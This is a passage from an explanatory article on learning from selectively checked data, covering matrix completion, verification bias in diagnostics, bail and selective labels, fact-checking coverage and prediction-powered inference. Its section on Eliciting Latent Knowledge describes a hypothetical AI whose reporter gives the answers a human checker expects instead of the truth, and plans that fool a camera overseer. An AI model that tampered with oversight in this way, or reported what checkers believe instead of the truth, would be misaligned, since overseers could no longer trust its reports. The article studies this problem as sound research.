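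For a single missing entry in an N-by-N table, Choi and Yuan calculate that the error of their method shrinks like 1/√N, while the 2021 theory of synthetic nearest neighbors guarantees only 1/N^¼. At N = 10,000, that is 0.01 against 0.1, before constants. The difference may come mostly from the proof rather than the method, because under the variance formula from 2026, the standard deviation of the error of synthetic nearest neighbors also shrinks like 1/√N if the weights are spread evenly over N anchors. Agarwal and colleagues compared synthetic nearest neighbors with another estimator designed for panels, on 500-by-500 tables whose units adopted a policy at different times. The two had nearly the same errors in one setting, and synthetic nearest neighbors had slightly higher errors in the other. A method designed for panels can exploit the regular shape of the gaps, but it doesn't help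 with irregular gaps like those in a film service's data.

Choi and Yuan applied their method to an experiment by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which in October 2016 raised the minimum price step for some small stocks from one cent to five. The data cover 1,461 stocks, of which 735 kept the old rules and each of the others followed one of three new sets. The outcome was the effective spread, a measure of what it costs to trade a stock.

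This requires four tables, one for each set of rules. For the first new set, the analyst sees only 254 stocks, and only during the pilot. To fill in the other 1,207, Choi and Yuan assume that the differences between stocks under the new rules are combinations of patterns that also appear under the old ones. A statistical test supported this assumption. They found that the effects of the rules differed significantly between stocks and changed over time, whereas earlier studies had assumed that each rule had one constant effect.

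### New combinations of familiar parts

A block can also be missing because certain combinations have never occurred. A robot may have handled heavy boxes and light bottles, but never a heavy bottle. Simchowitz, Gupta and Zhang (2023), in *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift*, treat this as matrix completion. They divide the table into four blocks, of which the training data cover three:

M₁₁ (seen) and M₁₂ (seen)

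M₂₁ (seen) and M₂₂ (never seen)

If the table has exactly low rank and no noise, and M₁₁ has the same rank as the whole table, then M₂₂ = M₂₁ M₁₁⁺ M₁₂. Here M₁₁⁺ is the pseudoinverse of M₁₁, and multiplying by it generalizes division. For example, if the blocks are single numbers with M₁₁ = 2, M₂₁ = 3 and M₁₂ = 4, then M₂₂ = 3 × 4 / 2 = 6.

Real tables rarely have exactly low rank. Their patterns usually fade gradually, without a sharp drop after the first few, and earlier results for this kind of gap did not cover such tables. Simchowitz and colleagues consider tables where the strength of the i-th pattern falls like 1/i^(1+γ). With γ = 1, the second pattern is a quarter as strong as the first, and the third is a ninth as strong. They prove that fitting a low-rank model once can work if the fitted patterns are not too weak and γ is above 3, which makes the second pattern less than a sixteenth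 as strong as the first. A procedure with two rounds of training works for any γ above zero. It first fits a model with more patterns than necessary, then discards the weak ones that follow a clear drop in strength. Finally, it trains a smaller model to match both the observed data and the reduced model's predictions on M₁₁.

One of their examples shows why the extra round is necessary. Suppose the true value is 1 in every cell, and the analyst fits a model with two hidden traits that assigns (1, 0) to every row and column in the first half of the table and (1, 1) to every row and column in the second half. The model fits the data perfectly because it predicts 1 in all three observed blocks, but it predicts 2 throughout the unseen block. The two-round procedure would discard the second trait, because that trait contributes nothing to M₁₁.

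That would be a mistake if the second trait were real. The true table could have 1s in the three observed blocks and 2s in the fourth, and the training data would be identical. Simchowitz and colleagues exclude this table by assuming that every trait that matters in the unseen block also appears in M₁₁ and is not too much weaker there. Anyone who checks only familiar facts and extrapolates to unfamiliar ones needs a similar assumption, and the observed blocks cannot show whether it is true.

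## Outcomes seen only when someone decides to look: bail and medical tests

People who rate songs choose which of their own opinions to reveal, but in hospitals and courts an expert decides which outcomes become known, often by trying to predict them. Doctors order a definitive examination for patients they suspect are ill, and judges release defendants they expect to stay out of trouble. In a table with one row per person, the outcome column is then filled in mainly for people the expert expected to be ill or to stay out of trouble.

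### Patients with a positive test

Researchers judge a medical test by its sensitivity, the share of ill patients who test positive, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients who test negative. To calculate either, they need a reference standard, such as a biopsy, that shows who is really ill. But doctors often give the reference standard mainly to patients who have tested positive. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt et al., 2011) gives several reasons. If a scan for cancer finds nothing, the surgeon has nowhere to take a biopsy. Angiography is the best way to detect a clot in the lungs, but it is invasive and risky, so doctors consider it unethical for low-risk patients. Statisticians call the error caused by this selective checking verification bias.

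Suppose 1,000 patients take a test and 100 of them are ill. The test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Doctors examine everyone who tests positive, but only a random 10% of those who test negative.

| Test result | All ill | All healthy | Examined and ill | Examined and healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 80 | 90 | 80 | 90 |
| Negative | 20 | 810 | 2 | 81 |

Of the 82 examined patients who are ill, 80 tested positive, so the test seems to have a sensitivity of 97.6%. Of the 171 who are healthy, 81 tested negative, so its specificity seems to be 47.4%. A researcher who used only the examined patients would conclude that the test rarely misses an illness but wrongly flags more than half of healthy people.

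Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983. *Partial Verification Bias Correction Using Inverse Probability Bootstrap Sampling* gives their formula for sensitivity, which in words is

P(positive) × P(ill | positive, examined) / [P(positive) × P(ill | positive, examined) + P(negative) × P(ill | negative, examined)]

In the example, this is

(0.17 × 80/170) / (0.17 × 80/170 + 0.83 × 2/83) = 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.02) = 0.8

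The correction is the same as inverse propensity weighting. Patients who test positive have a propensity of 1 and those who test negative have a propensity of 0.1, so each examined patient with a negative test counts ten times. The two ill patients among them count as 20 and the 81 healthy ones as 810, which restores both true figures. The hospital can get the propensities from its own records because it knows everyone's test result. The online shop could not do this because the chance of responding depended on ratings it never saw.

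*Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* examines a breast cancer test that draws cells through a thin needle. Correcting for verification bias lowered the test's estimated sensitivity from 97% to 86% and hardly changed its specificity. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, Greenes and Begg reviewed 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 and found unrecognized verification bias in 26% of them.

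### Signs that nobody recorded

The correction assumes that only the test result affects who gets the examination, so the diagnoses are missing at random given that result. Doctors may also consider how ill a patient looks, which is often not recorded in the data.

Suppose they still examine 83 of the 830 patients who tested negative, but choose them by impression and find 10 of the 20 ill patients and 73 of the 810 healthy ones. The correction counts each of these patients ten times, giving 100 ill and 730 healthy. The estimated sensitivity is then 80/180, or 44%, although the true figure is 80%. Without the correction, the estimate would be 80/90, or 89%, which is much closer.

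The hospital would have the same records if the test really missed 100 ill patients and doctors chose whom to examine at random. Researchers therefore cannot test the assumption with the data they have, as de Groot and colleagues point out. They advise recording everything that might influence the decision to examine, then using all of it to fill in several plausible diagnoses for each unexamined patient. If unrecorded signs may still matter, researchers can calculate how much the estimates would change under different assumptions about those signs.

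### Very few missed cases

Even when the assumption holds, the correction can depend on a few patients. In the first example, doctors find two ill patients among the 83 with negative tests. If they had found one, the corrected sensitivity would be 89%, and if they had found three, it would be 73%. They had about a 12% chance of finding none and concluding that the test never misses an illness.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, simulated a screening study of 5,000 people and then hid about 90% of the diagnoses at random, more often for people with low test results. They measured the test's accuracy by its AUC, the probability that an ill person has a higher test result than a healthy one. The true AUC was 0.750, but estimates corrected for the hidden diagnoses ranged from 0.550 to 0.852 across five random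 selections of which diagnoses to hide. Over 2,000 repetitions, the average corrected estimate was close to the true AUC, but only 77% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value.

They found the same weakness in published work. In one study of a cervical cancer test, doctors gave the definitive examination to 122 of 435 participants, and the study reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. One additional missed case would have reduced that figure to 70%.

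If doctors examine nobody with a negative test, no weighting can help. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* calls this extreme verification bias and notes that researchers cannot estimate the share of ill people who test positive or the share of healthy people who do. In the example, anywhere from none to all of the 830 patients with negative tests could be ill, so the sensitivity could be anything from about 9% to 100%. The hospital would still know that 80 of the 170 patients with positive tests are ill.

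Researchers sometimes fill this gap with a cheaper check. In a study of a simple arm-straightening test for elbow fractures, patients with a positive result were supposed to get an X-ray, and those with a negative result a phone call seven to ten days later. The researchers combined the two kinds of answer as if they were equivalent. But 181 patients with a negative result had an X-ray anyway, so de Groot and colleagues could apply the correction using X-rays alone. The share of negative results that were correct fell below the 97% doctors wanted before relying on the test to rule out a fracture.

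### Defendants whom judges release

A judge who sets bail decides whether a defendant goes home before trial. The court learns whether the defendant would commit another crime or miss their hearing only if the judge releases them. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) formalized this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. In machine learning, a "label" is the outcome that a model learns to predict. Lenders face the same difficulty because they see repayment only on loans they approve. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, observes that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision process that researchers want to improve.

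A model trained on released defendants estimates how often people with given features fail when a judge has chosen to release them. Suppose judges release defendants with long criminal records only when a relative comes to court to vouch for them, and the court doesn't record who came. Among defendants with long records, the training data would include only those with support, so the model would underestimate the risk of releasing the others.

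In the terms used for ratings, this is selection on latent factors. A judge can react to a defendant's hidden traits but not to chance events after release. Synthetic nearest neighbors allows this kind of selection but needs other entries in the same row that reflect the same hidden traits. A bail record may have no other column that shows whether a defendant has a supportive family.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

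Lakkaraju and colleagues work around the missing outcomes by using differences in leniency between judges. If a court assigns cases at random, each judge sees a similar mix of defendants, so a lenient judge's records show what happens to some of the people a strict judge would have detained. Their method, contraction, has four steps, shown here with invented numbers.

1. Take the most lenient judge. Of 1,000 defendants, this judge released 900, and 180 of those failed, meaning that they reoffended or missed a hearing.
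2. Take a stricter judge, who released 800 of 1,000 similar defendants, of whom 136 failed.
3. Let an algorithm rank the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by risk, and remove the 100 it considers riskiest.
4. Count the failures among the remaining 800.

Every outcome in the last step is on record because the lenient judge released everyone involved. If 125 of the 800 failed, the algorithm would have done better than the strict judge at the same release rate.

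The method doesn't require anyone to record what the judges saw. But it evaluates the algorithm only in combination with the lenient judge, who has already detained 100 people. The algorithm might have released some of them, and the comparison cannot show how that would have turned out. The method also cannot evaluate any policy that releases more than 90% of defendants. Lakkaraju and colleagues tested contraction on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice.

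Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues applied these ideas to New York City in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). In their simulation, releasing defendants in order of predicted risk could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. The simulation had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, so these figures rest on more assumptions than the comparison between judges. In a later study of the city's judges, Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

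### The judge as an instrument

Contraction evaluates an existing algorithm, whereas Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, use the same differences between judges to train one. They treat the assigned judge as an instrument, like the random reminders in the shop example. This requires that, among defendants with the same recorded features, the assignment be unrelated to their hidden traits and to how they would behave if released.

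As with the reminders, finding the exact failure rate among all defendants takes a further assumption, here that the gap between judges' release rates is unrelated to risk once the recorded features are taken into account. With two judges and defendants who all have the same recorded features, the failure rate is then

(share released and failing under the lenient judge − the same share under the strict judge) / (difference in release rates)

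= (0.180 − 0.136) / (0.90 − 0.80) = 0.44

The formula's answer of 44% is impossible, because the overall rate must lie between 18%, if none of the lenient judge's 100 detained defendants would have failed, and 28%, if all of them would have. The formula goes wrong because the judges in this example disagree mostly about risky defendants, which violates the extra assumption. Chen, Li and Mao consider the conditions for an exact answer too strong for many settings, and derive bounds that apply when those conditions fail. In the example, the strict judge's records are consistent with any rate from 13.6% to 33.6%, so the lenient judge's range of 18% to 28% is the best available. Their training method can use these bounds by minimizing the highest error rate consistent with them.

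The 44% is the failure rate of the extra 100 people whom the lenient judge released only if that judge would also have released everyone the strict judge did. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* shows how this condition can fail, using an example about liability for negligence. One judge finds 95% of negligent people and 5% of careful people liable, while another finds 55% of negligent people and 45% of careful people liable. The first judge is stricter overall, at 59% against 51%, but far more lenient toward careful people. Overall rates don't show this reversal, so a study that compares judges by those rates can reach misleading conclusions.

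### Cases on which every expert agrees

Differences between judges don't help with defendants whom no judge would release. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, give an example from New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder or for allegedly violating a domestic violence protective order may be ineligible for release. The propensity for ineligible defendants is zero. Experts are more likely to agree on cases that are easy to judge, so expertise itself can violate positivity. A model trained on released defendants can produce risk scores for these people only by extrapolating from others.

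They address this by using the experts' agreement in place of the missing outcome. They first train a model to predict the experts' decisions, which are on record for every case. When the estimated chance of observing an outcome falls below a small threshold, they fill in the outcome that the experts' decision implies. In bail, they count a defendant whom nearly every judge would detain as someone who would have failed if released. Inverse propensity weighting then corrects for the remaining selection, provided that selection depends only on recorded features.

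They tested this on records from a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using only the first report about each of 47,305 children. Call workers decide which reports to investigate, and the researchers could see whether a child was later placed outside the home only if a worker investigated. With a threshold of 5%, adding the workers' decisions did not change overall accuracy, probably because workers were rarely that consistent in dismissing a report.

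The method helped considerably on an altered version of the data, in which the researchers relabeled the cases so that every report with an estimated 90% or lower chance of being investigated was dismissed and harmless. A model trained only on the investigated reports performed poorly on the dismissed ones, and testing it only on investigated reports did not reveal this. The relabeling made the experts right about every dismissed report, so the experiment shows only how much the method helps when its main assumption is true.

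Agreement can also come from a shared mistake or prejudice. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues warn in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) that the recorded data alone cannot show whether consistent experts are correct. In the bail example, if the law forbids release, unanimous detention reflects the law rather than anyone's prediction about the defendant.

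The 2021 paper also covers records in which only one expert assessed each case. Its method measures how much a predicted decision depends on each expert's past decisions. If the prediction is confident and many experts' decisions support it, the method infers that the experts would agree. On the hotline data, this improved precision for cases that workers considered dangerous but that did not necessarily lead to placement outside the home. The workers' judgment here adds information about risks that the recorded outcome misses, such as harm that a service could prevent without separating the family.

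*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' direct estimates of the missing outcomes in neurological prognosis, where treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery doctors observe. The paper uses standard measures of accuracy for patients whose outcome is certain, and experts' guesses about what would have happened for the others. Keeping the two groups separate lets readers see how much of a model's apparent accuracy depends on guesses, which the elbow study's combined figures did not show.

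### Bounds from 2026

Some comparisons between algorithms hold whatever the missing outcomes are. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) start from the worst-case approach described earlier and place no restriction on how judges choose whom to release. To test whether a new rule is better than the current one, they fill in every missing outcome so that the current rule is right about it. If the new rule still makes fewer errors, it is better for every possible set of missing outcomes.

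For example, suppose the current rule predicts that none of 1,000 similar defendants will reoffend. Judges released 800 of them, and 600 of those reoffended. The current rule does best if none of the 200 detained defendants would have reoffended, and it then makes 600 errors. Predicting that all 1,000 will reoffend would, in that case, make 200 errors among the released and 200 among the detained, so it makes at least 200 fewer errors than the current rule. If judges had released only 500 and 300 of those had reoffended, the current rule could make as few as 300 errors and the opposite prediction as many as 700, so the records would not show which prediction is better.

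Liu and colleagues extend this to two groups of people and to fairness, which they measure by how similar the groups' shares of each decision are. This measure depends only on the decisions, so missing outcomes don't affect it. When the test rules out the current algorithm, they can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and at least as fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. But their theorem requires some observed outcomes of both kinds for every type of person, so it doesn't cover defendants whom no judge releases.

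Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, gets narrower bounds by limiting how much hidden outcomes can differ from observed ones. If a share p of released people with certain features fail, the share among detained people with the same features must lie between

p / (p + Γ(1 − p)) and Γp / (1 − p + Γp)

where the analyst chooses Γ. This allows the odds of failing to differ by at most a factor of Γ. For the lenient judge, p is 0.2, and a Γ of 2 implies that between 11% and 33% of the detained defendants would have failed. The overall failure rate is then between 19.1% and 21.3%, compared with 18% to 28% without the limit. If half of the detained defendants would really have failed, the true rate is 23% and lies outside the narrower range. Γ would have to be at least 4 to include it, and the court's records cannot show this.

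Mansouri applies the limit to a model's largest errors, such as the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, and also ranks hidden outcomes by how worthwhile they are to recover. An outcome ranks high if its allowed range is wide and the size of the error depends heavily on it, relative to the cost of finding it out. The same ranking could help someone choose which claims to verify. In an experiment with loans whose repayment was known, Mansouri hid some outcomes and then revealed about 16% of them in this order. That removed a median of 61% of the remaining ambiguity, compared with 16% when the revealed loans were chosen at random. The ranking was bound to beat random choice because it targets the same ambiguity that the experiment measures, but the size of the gap shows that a small share of the loans accounted for most of that ambiguity.

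This strategy works only if the missing outcomes exist somewhere. A hospital that has lost track of a patient may find the diagnosis in another hospital's records, but a detained defendant has no outcome to find, because the defendant was never released.

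## Verifying only familiar facts: what the checks leave open

Most factual claims are true or false whether or not anyone checks them, whereas a defendant who was detained has no outcome on release to find. People check only some claims, often those whose answers are easy to find. Using the checked claims to judge the rest is a matrix completion problem in which the checked claims are the observed entries.

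### Three towns

Suppose a researcher wants to count the schools, post offices and abandoned mines in three towns. Public registers list the schools and post offices, so the researcher has checked all six of those counts. Counting mines takes a survey, and the researcher has surveyed only Town A.

| | Schools | Post offices | Mines, true number | Mines, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 1 | 2 | 1 (checked) | 1 |
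| Town B | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Town C | 3 | 6 | 2 | 3 |

The two familiar columns are multiples of each other. A rank-one completion makes the mines column a multiple of them too, and the one mine in Town A fixes the multiple. The completion agrees with all seven checks but gets the other two entries wrong.

Testing on held-out familiar entries does not reveal this. If the researcher hides the number of post offices in Town B, the completion recovers it exactly from the remaining numbers. The same is true of the other five familiar entries, so the measured error is zero.

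Weighting cannot help either, because the unchecked mine counts have a propensity of zero. The weighted error stays at zero even if the researcher counts the survey of Town A a thousand times.

That survey did not test the completion. If it had found seven mines, the completion would have predicted 14 and 21 for the other towns and fitted the checks just as well. *A Characterization of Deterministic Sampling Patterns for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (Pimentel-Alarcón, Boston and Nowak, 2015) gives the general rule. In a table of rank r, nobody can complete a column with fewer than r observed entries. If a column has exactly r, an analyst who knows the table's patterns can complete it, but those r entries would have fitted any patterns. A column can contradict the patterns only if it has at least r + 1 observed entries.

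A second mine survey, in either Town B or Town C, would therefore expose the error. In Town B the researcher would find three mines instead of two, which no rank-one table can fit. But switching to rank two would not determine the last missing entry. The schools and post offices supply only one pattern and the mines have to supply the other, so any number of mines in Town C gives a table of rank two or less, and the researcher has to survey the mines in all three towns.

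Checking additional familiar columns would not reduce this number. A thousand columns proportional to 1, 2, 3 still supply only one pattern, and the mines lie outside their span, so they fail a condition that synthetic nearest neighbors also needs. Surveying another unfamiliar column could help. Suppose a full survey of quarries finds 2, 5 and 5. If the table has rank two, surveys of mines in Towns A and B then show that the mines equal the quarries minus the schools, which correctly gives two mines in Town C. With 1,000 towns, someone would have to survey one unfamiliar column in full, or many in part, to learn the second pattern. After that, two well-placed checks would usually be enough to complete each new column, and a third would test the result.

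Pimentel-Alarcón and his colleagues prove their results for almost every table. The exceptions, such as a rank-two table whose columns all lie on one line, would have probability zero if the columns were drawn at random. But people who choose what to check may well produce a table close to one of these exceptions, because the columns they find familiar tend to resemble one another.

### What is true and what a checker would believe

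Someone who assumes that larger towns have more of everything would also guess 1, 2 and 3 mines. A model trained on the seven checks could therefore have learned to give either the true number or the number that a typical checker would believe. These two rules agree on everything the researcher has checked but differ in Towns B and C.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, examine this ambiguity in an imagined AI system that guards a diamond. The system includes a predictor of what a camera will show after a series of actions, and people approve plans whose predicted video looks good. A plan might win approval by tampering with the camera or replacing the diamond with a fake. The predictor would have to account for the tampering to predict the video accurately, so the researchers want to train a "reporter" that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions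 such as whether the diamond is still there.

The simplest way to train it is to ask only about situations in which people are sure of the answer, and hope that the reporter will also answer honestly in harder ones. Christiano and his colleagues describe two reporters that would both do perfectly in training:

- The direct translator takes the prediction model's own account of what is happening and puts it into human terms.
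- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the video.

In the easy situations people are right, so the two reporters give the same answers. If a plan fools the camera in a way people cannot detect, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe. The training data give no reason to prefer either reporter. If the people labeling the data ever make a mistake, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces the mistake.

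This argument shows that the training method can fail, but not how often it would fail. The researchers want a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject any method if they can describe a plausible way for it to fail. They also find it plausible that the direct translator is the more natural rule to learn, since the prediction model has already inferred what is happening. Experiments are needed to determine which rule a model learns in practice, and researchers have begun to run them on language models.

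One response is to add a preference among the rules that fit the data, as matrix completion does when it prefers low rank. This works only if the preference favors the right rule, and in the three towns the preference for low rank produced the wrong mine counts. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a follow-up from the same group, describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers are sensitive to the prediction model's internal state. But a reporter could use that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible after seeing the video. Its answers would then vary with the state without being any more truthful.

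A check can distinguish the two rules only if a typical checker would get the answer wrong and the recorded answer comes from a better method. The mine survey in Town B is such a check, but asking more people to guess the number of mines is not, however many of them agree.

### How fact-checkers choose claims

Professional fact-checkers mostly check claims they expect to be able to settle. Cazzamatta (2025), in *The truth game*, interviewed 40 of them and analyzed 3,154 of their articles from eight countries. They checked a claim only if it could be verified in principle, enough data was available, and it had spread widely enough that a correction would not simply draw attention to it. Fact-checkers interviewed for *Human and technological infrastructures of fact-checking* (2022) also leave out claims they cannot verify from records and other sources.

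Familiarity also affects which claims get checked. Full Fact (2025), a British fact-checking charity, says its AI tools are especially useful for finding claims that match ones it has already checked. Its staff have seen politicians and journalists confuse the number of patients on health service waiting lists with the number of cases well over 50 times, and their earlier work makes each new correction fairly easy. Correcting repeated claims is a sensible use of limited time, but it provides little information about other kinds of claims.

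Measuring what fact-checkers leave out requires a list of claims from another source. Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024), in *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, started from 135 false, misleading or unsupported rumors that spread on Twitter around the 2022 US midterm elections. They searched Google for a fact-check of each rumor and found fact-checks for 63 of them.

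| Rumors | Fact-checked | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| About statistically improbable results | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| About people being prevented from voting | 6 | 32 | 19% |
| Spread unusually fast on the first day | 14 | 26 | 54% |
| All | 63 | 135 | 47% |

Published voting figures can refute a rumor about improbable results, but a rumor about voter suppression may rest on one person's account of events at a polling station. Wack and his colleagues see this as a tendency to choose claims that are easy to prove false. How fast a rumor spread made little difference. That does not contradict Cazzamatta, because the list already excluded rumors that had hardly spread. There were only nine rumors about improbable results, and the search may have missed some fact-checks, but a difference as large as 100% versus 19% is unlikely to be due to chance.

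The truth of a claim also affects whether a verdict appears, so the missing verdicts are partly self-masking. Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* that fact-checkers drop some investigations that are inconclusive or find no misinformation. Published checks are therefore biased toward false claims and clear-cut cases.

Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, compared professional fact-checkers' verdicts with verdicts on claims that fact-checkers had not chosen. They collected requests from January and February 2026 in which X users asked the platform's AI assistant, Grok, whether a post was true. Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 posts and judged 51.4% of them true. Only 8% of about 116,000 verdicts from 39 professional organizations were "true". A program that called every claim untrue would match 92% of the professional verdicts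 but fewer than half of Grok's.

The gap measures selection only roughly, because users ask about posts they doubt rather than a random sample of what they read, and because Grok makes mistakes. In a sample of Grok's verdicts, those of a second AI system, Perplexity, matched 84% of the "true" ones and 80% of the "false" ones. But one professional organization, Wisconsin Watch, answers questions from readers, and 73.7% of its checks came out true. This suggests that the low share of true verdicts elsewhere depends more on which claims fact-checkers choose than on how they judge them.

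### The error rate among checked answers

People who check a source's answers may find too few errors if they avoid the hard questions. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) derives the size of this bias for forecasts whose outcomes only sometimes become known. Applied to checked answers, the result is

true error rate = error rate among checked answers − Cov(p, e) / π

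Here p is the probability that someone checks an answer, e is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and π is the average of p. The covariance is negative when people check wrong answers less often than right ones.

Suppose a model answers 900 easy questions with 18 errors and 100 hard ones with 40 errors, for a true error rate of 5.8%. If people check each easy answer with probability 0.20 and each hard one with probability 0.01, they will on average check 181 answers and find four errors, for an apparent error rate of 2.2%. The covariance is about −0.0065 and π is 0.181, so the formula adds back the missing 3.6 percentage points. But nobody could calculate the covariance from the checks alone, because it also depends on the errors in the unchecked answers.

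### Drawing claims at random within levels of difficulty

An auditor can avoid this problem by choosing at random which answers to check. Sampling each level of difficulty separately ensures that the hard questions are represented. For the 1,000 answers, the auditor might draw 100 of the 900 easy ones and 50 of the 100 hard ones. On average, these contain two and 20 errors. Each easy answer had a 1 in 9 chance of selection and each hard one a 1 in 2 chance, so the estimated error rate is

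(2 × 9 + 20 × 2) / 1,000 = 5.8%

This is inverse propensity weighting with propensities that the auditor has set and so knows exactly. The weights are necessary because without them the estimated error rate would be 14.7% (22 errors in 150 checks). The standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, compared with about 1.8 for 150 answers drawn from the whole set. If the auditor misjudges difficulty and puts some hard questions in the easy group, the estimate becomes less precise but remains unbiased.

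A random sample with no errors also lets an auditor estimate an upper limit on the error rate. If a share p of all claims is wrong, the probability that n random checks find no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.01 and n = 300, this is about 0.049. An error rate of 1% or more would therefore produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For other large samples, the limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks.

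The limit applies only to the set of claims from which the auditor drew the sample. If all 300 checks come from familiar claims, the auditor learns nothing about unfamiliar ones. Even a sample from the whole set may tell the auditor little about a small group within it. If unfamiliar claims make up 0.5% of the total and all of them are wrong, there is still a 22% chance that 300 checks will find no error. An auditor who wants a 1% limit for unfamiliar claims needs about 300 random checks among those claims alone.

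For the three towns, checking one random entry from the whole table has a 2 in 9 chance of finding a wrong mine count. Choosing the entry from the mines column instead raises the chance to 2 in 3.

### Prediction-powered inference

Careful checks are expensive, while a model can judge every claim cheaply but with errors. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a small number of checks with a large number of predictions. Let Y be 1 if a claim is true and 0 if it is false, and let f be the model's prediction of Y. The estimated share of true claims is

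(average of f over N unchecked claims) − (average of f − Y over n checked claims)

The second term estimates how much the model overstates the share of true claims. The 95% confidence interval extends on either side of the estimate by

1.96 × √( variance of (f − Y) / n + variance of f / N )

Since N is large, the width depends mainly on the model's errors in the checked claims.

Suppose a model labels 90% of 100,000 claims true, and people check another 400 drawn at random from the same source. Of these 400, the model labels 32 false claims true and eight true claims false. It therefore overstates the share of true claims by 24/400, or 6 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 84%. The interval is about ±3.0 points, compared with ±3.6 from the 400 checks alone. Reaching ±3.0 points without the model would take about 560 checks.

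Angelopoulos and his colleagues tested the method on data for which they knew all the true answers. They needed 21 field labels with satellite predictions, and 35 without, to show that some of the Amazon rainforest had disappeared. They needed 189 human labels instead of 449 to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms. Treating the predictions as true gave intervals that missed the correct answer in every application.

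The formula has the same form as the doubly robust estimate for recommenders, except that every claim has an equal, known propensity. Because the propensity is known, a poor model does not bias the result, but it can make the interval wider than it would be from the checks alone. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that gives less weight to the predictions when they are uninformative.

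The guarantee depends on choosing the claims to check at random, because the model's errors on the checked claims have to represent its errors on the others. Suppose all the mistakes in the example concern unfamiliar claims, but people check 400 familiar ones. They find no errors, so the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 90%. The predictions also shrink the interval to about ±0.2 points, which makes the estimate look far more certain even though the true share is 84%.

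Song and colleagues simulated this kind of selection with data on house prices. Every method they tried was biased, including the ordinary analysis of only the labeled houses. They say the assumption that labels are representative is largely untestable, and advise researchers to justify it through their study design. Some versions of the method allow some items to be more likely to be checked than others, provided every item's probability is known and above zero, so an audit that checks items at different rates by difficulty can supply the labels.

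The model also must not be trained on the claims used to correct it. It would tend to make fewer errors on those claims than on others, again making the correction too small and the interval too narrow. Holding back some of the random checks from training avoids this.

If people choose which answers to reveal, as the shop's customers did, Chen and colleagues' linear program may still give useful bounds.

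### Claims that nobody can check

Random sampling determines which claims people try to check, but it does not guarantee that they will find an answer. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (2021) notes that many governments choose not to publish reliable official statistics, which makes some claims virtually impossible to verify. Full Fact has a similar difficulty with audio recordings, because experts often cannot tell whether a voice is genuine, and a fake may come from a skilled impersonator instead of an AI system.

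Suppose an auditor draws 300 claims at random and finds no errors in 270 of them, but cannot verify or refute the other 30. The error rate in the sample could be from zero to 10%, and as with Manski's worst-case bounds, a larger sample would not narrow this range. Reporting "no errors in 270 checks" would reintroduce the selection bias that the random draw was meant to prevent. The auditor should report the 30 separately, and can narrow the range only with an assumption about them or a new way to check them.

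Such claims can sometimes be checked with new tools. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues studied 112 fact-checks of content that might have come from AI. In 13 of them, the evidence included a Google watermark that only a special detector can find.

Computer-checked proofs do the same for some hard claims in mathematics. Finding a proof can take years, but once someone has written it in a formal language, a program can verify that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The check does not depend on whether the theorem is familiar or a typical mathematician would have believed it, so it can distinguish a model that gives true answers from one that gives the answers people expect, even on questions that no person could settle by inspection.

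People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, since a program can verify a flawless proof of the wrong theorem. A statement that nobody has proved may be false, unprovable from the chosen axioms or merely difficult, so the statements with verified proofs are not a random sample of mathematics. No proof can establish how many mines there are in Town B, because that takes a survey.

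## Language models trained on answers that people can check

Developers train many language models on questions whose answers people can check, such as school mathematics, and then use the models on questions whose answers are much harder to check. The hope is that the training carries over to the harder questions, which researchers call easy-to-hard generalization. In a table with one row per question and a column for the correct answer, that column is filled in for the easy questions and empty for the hard ones. The mask depends on difficulty, much as the mask for songs depended on how much listeners liked them.

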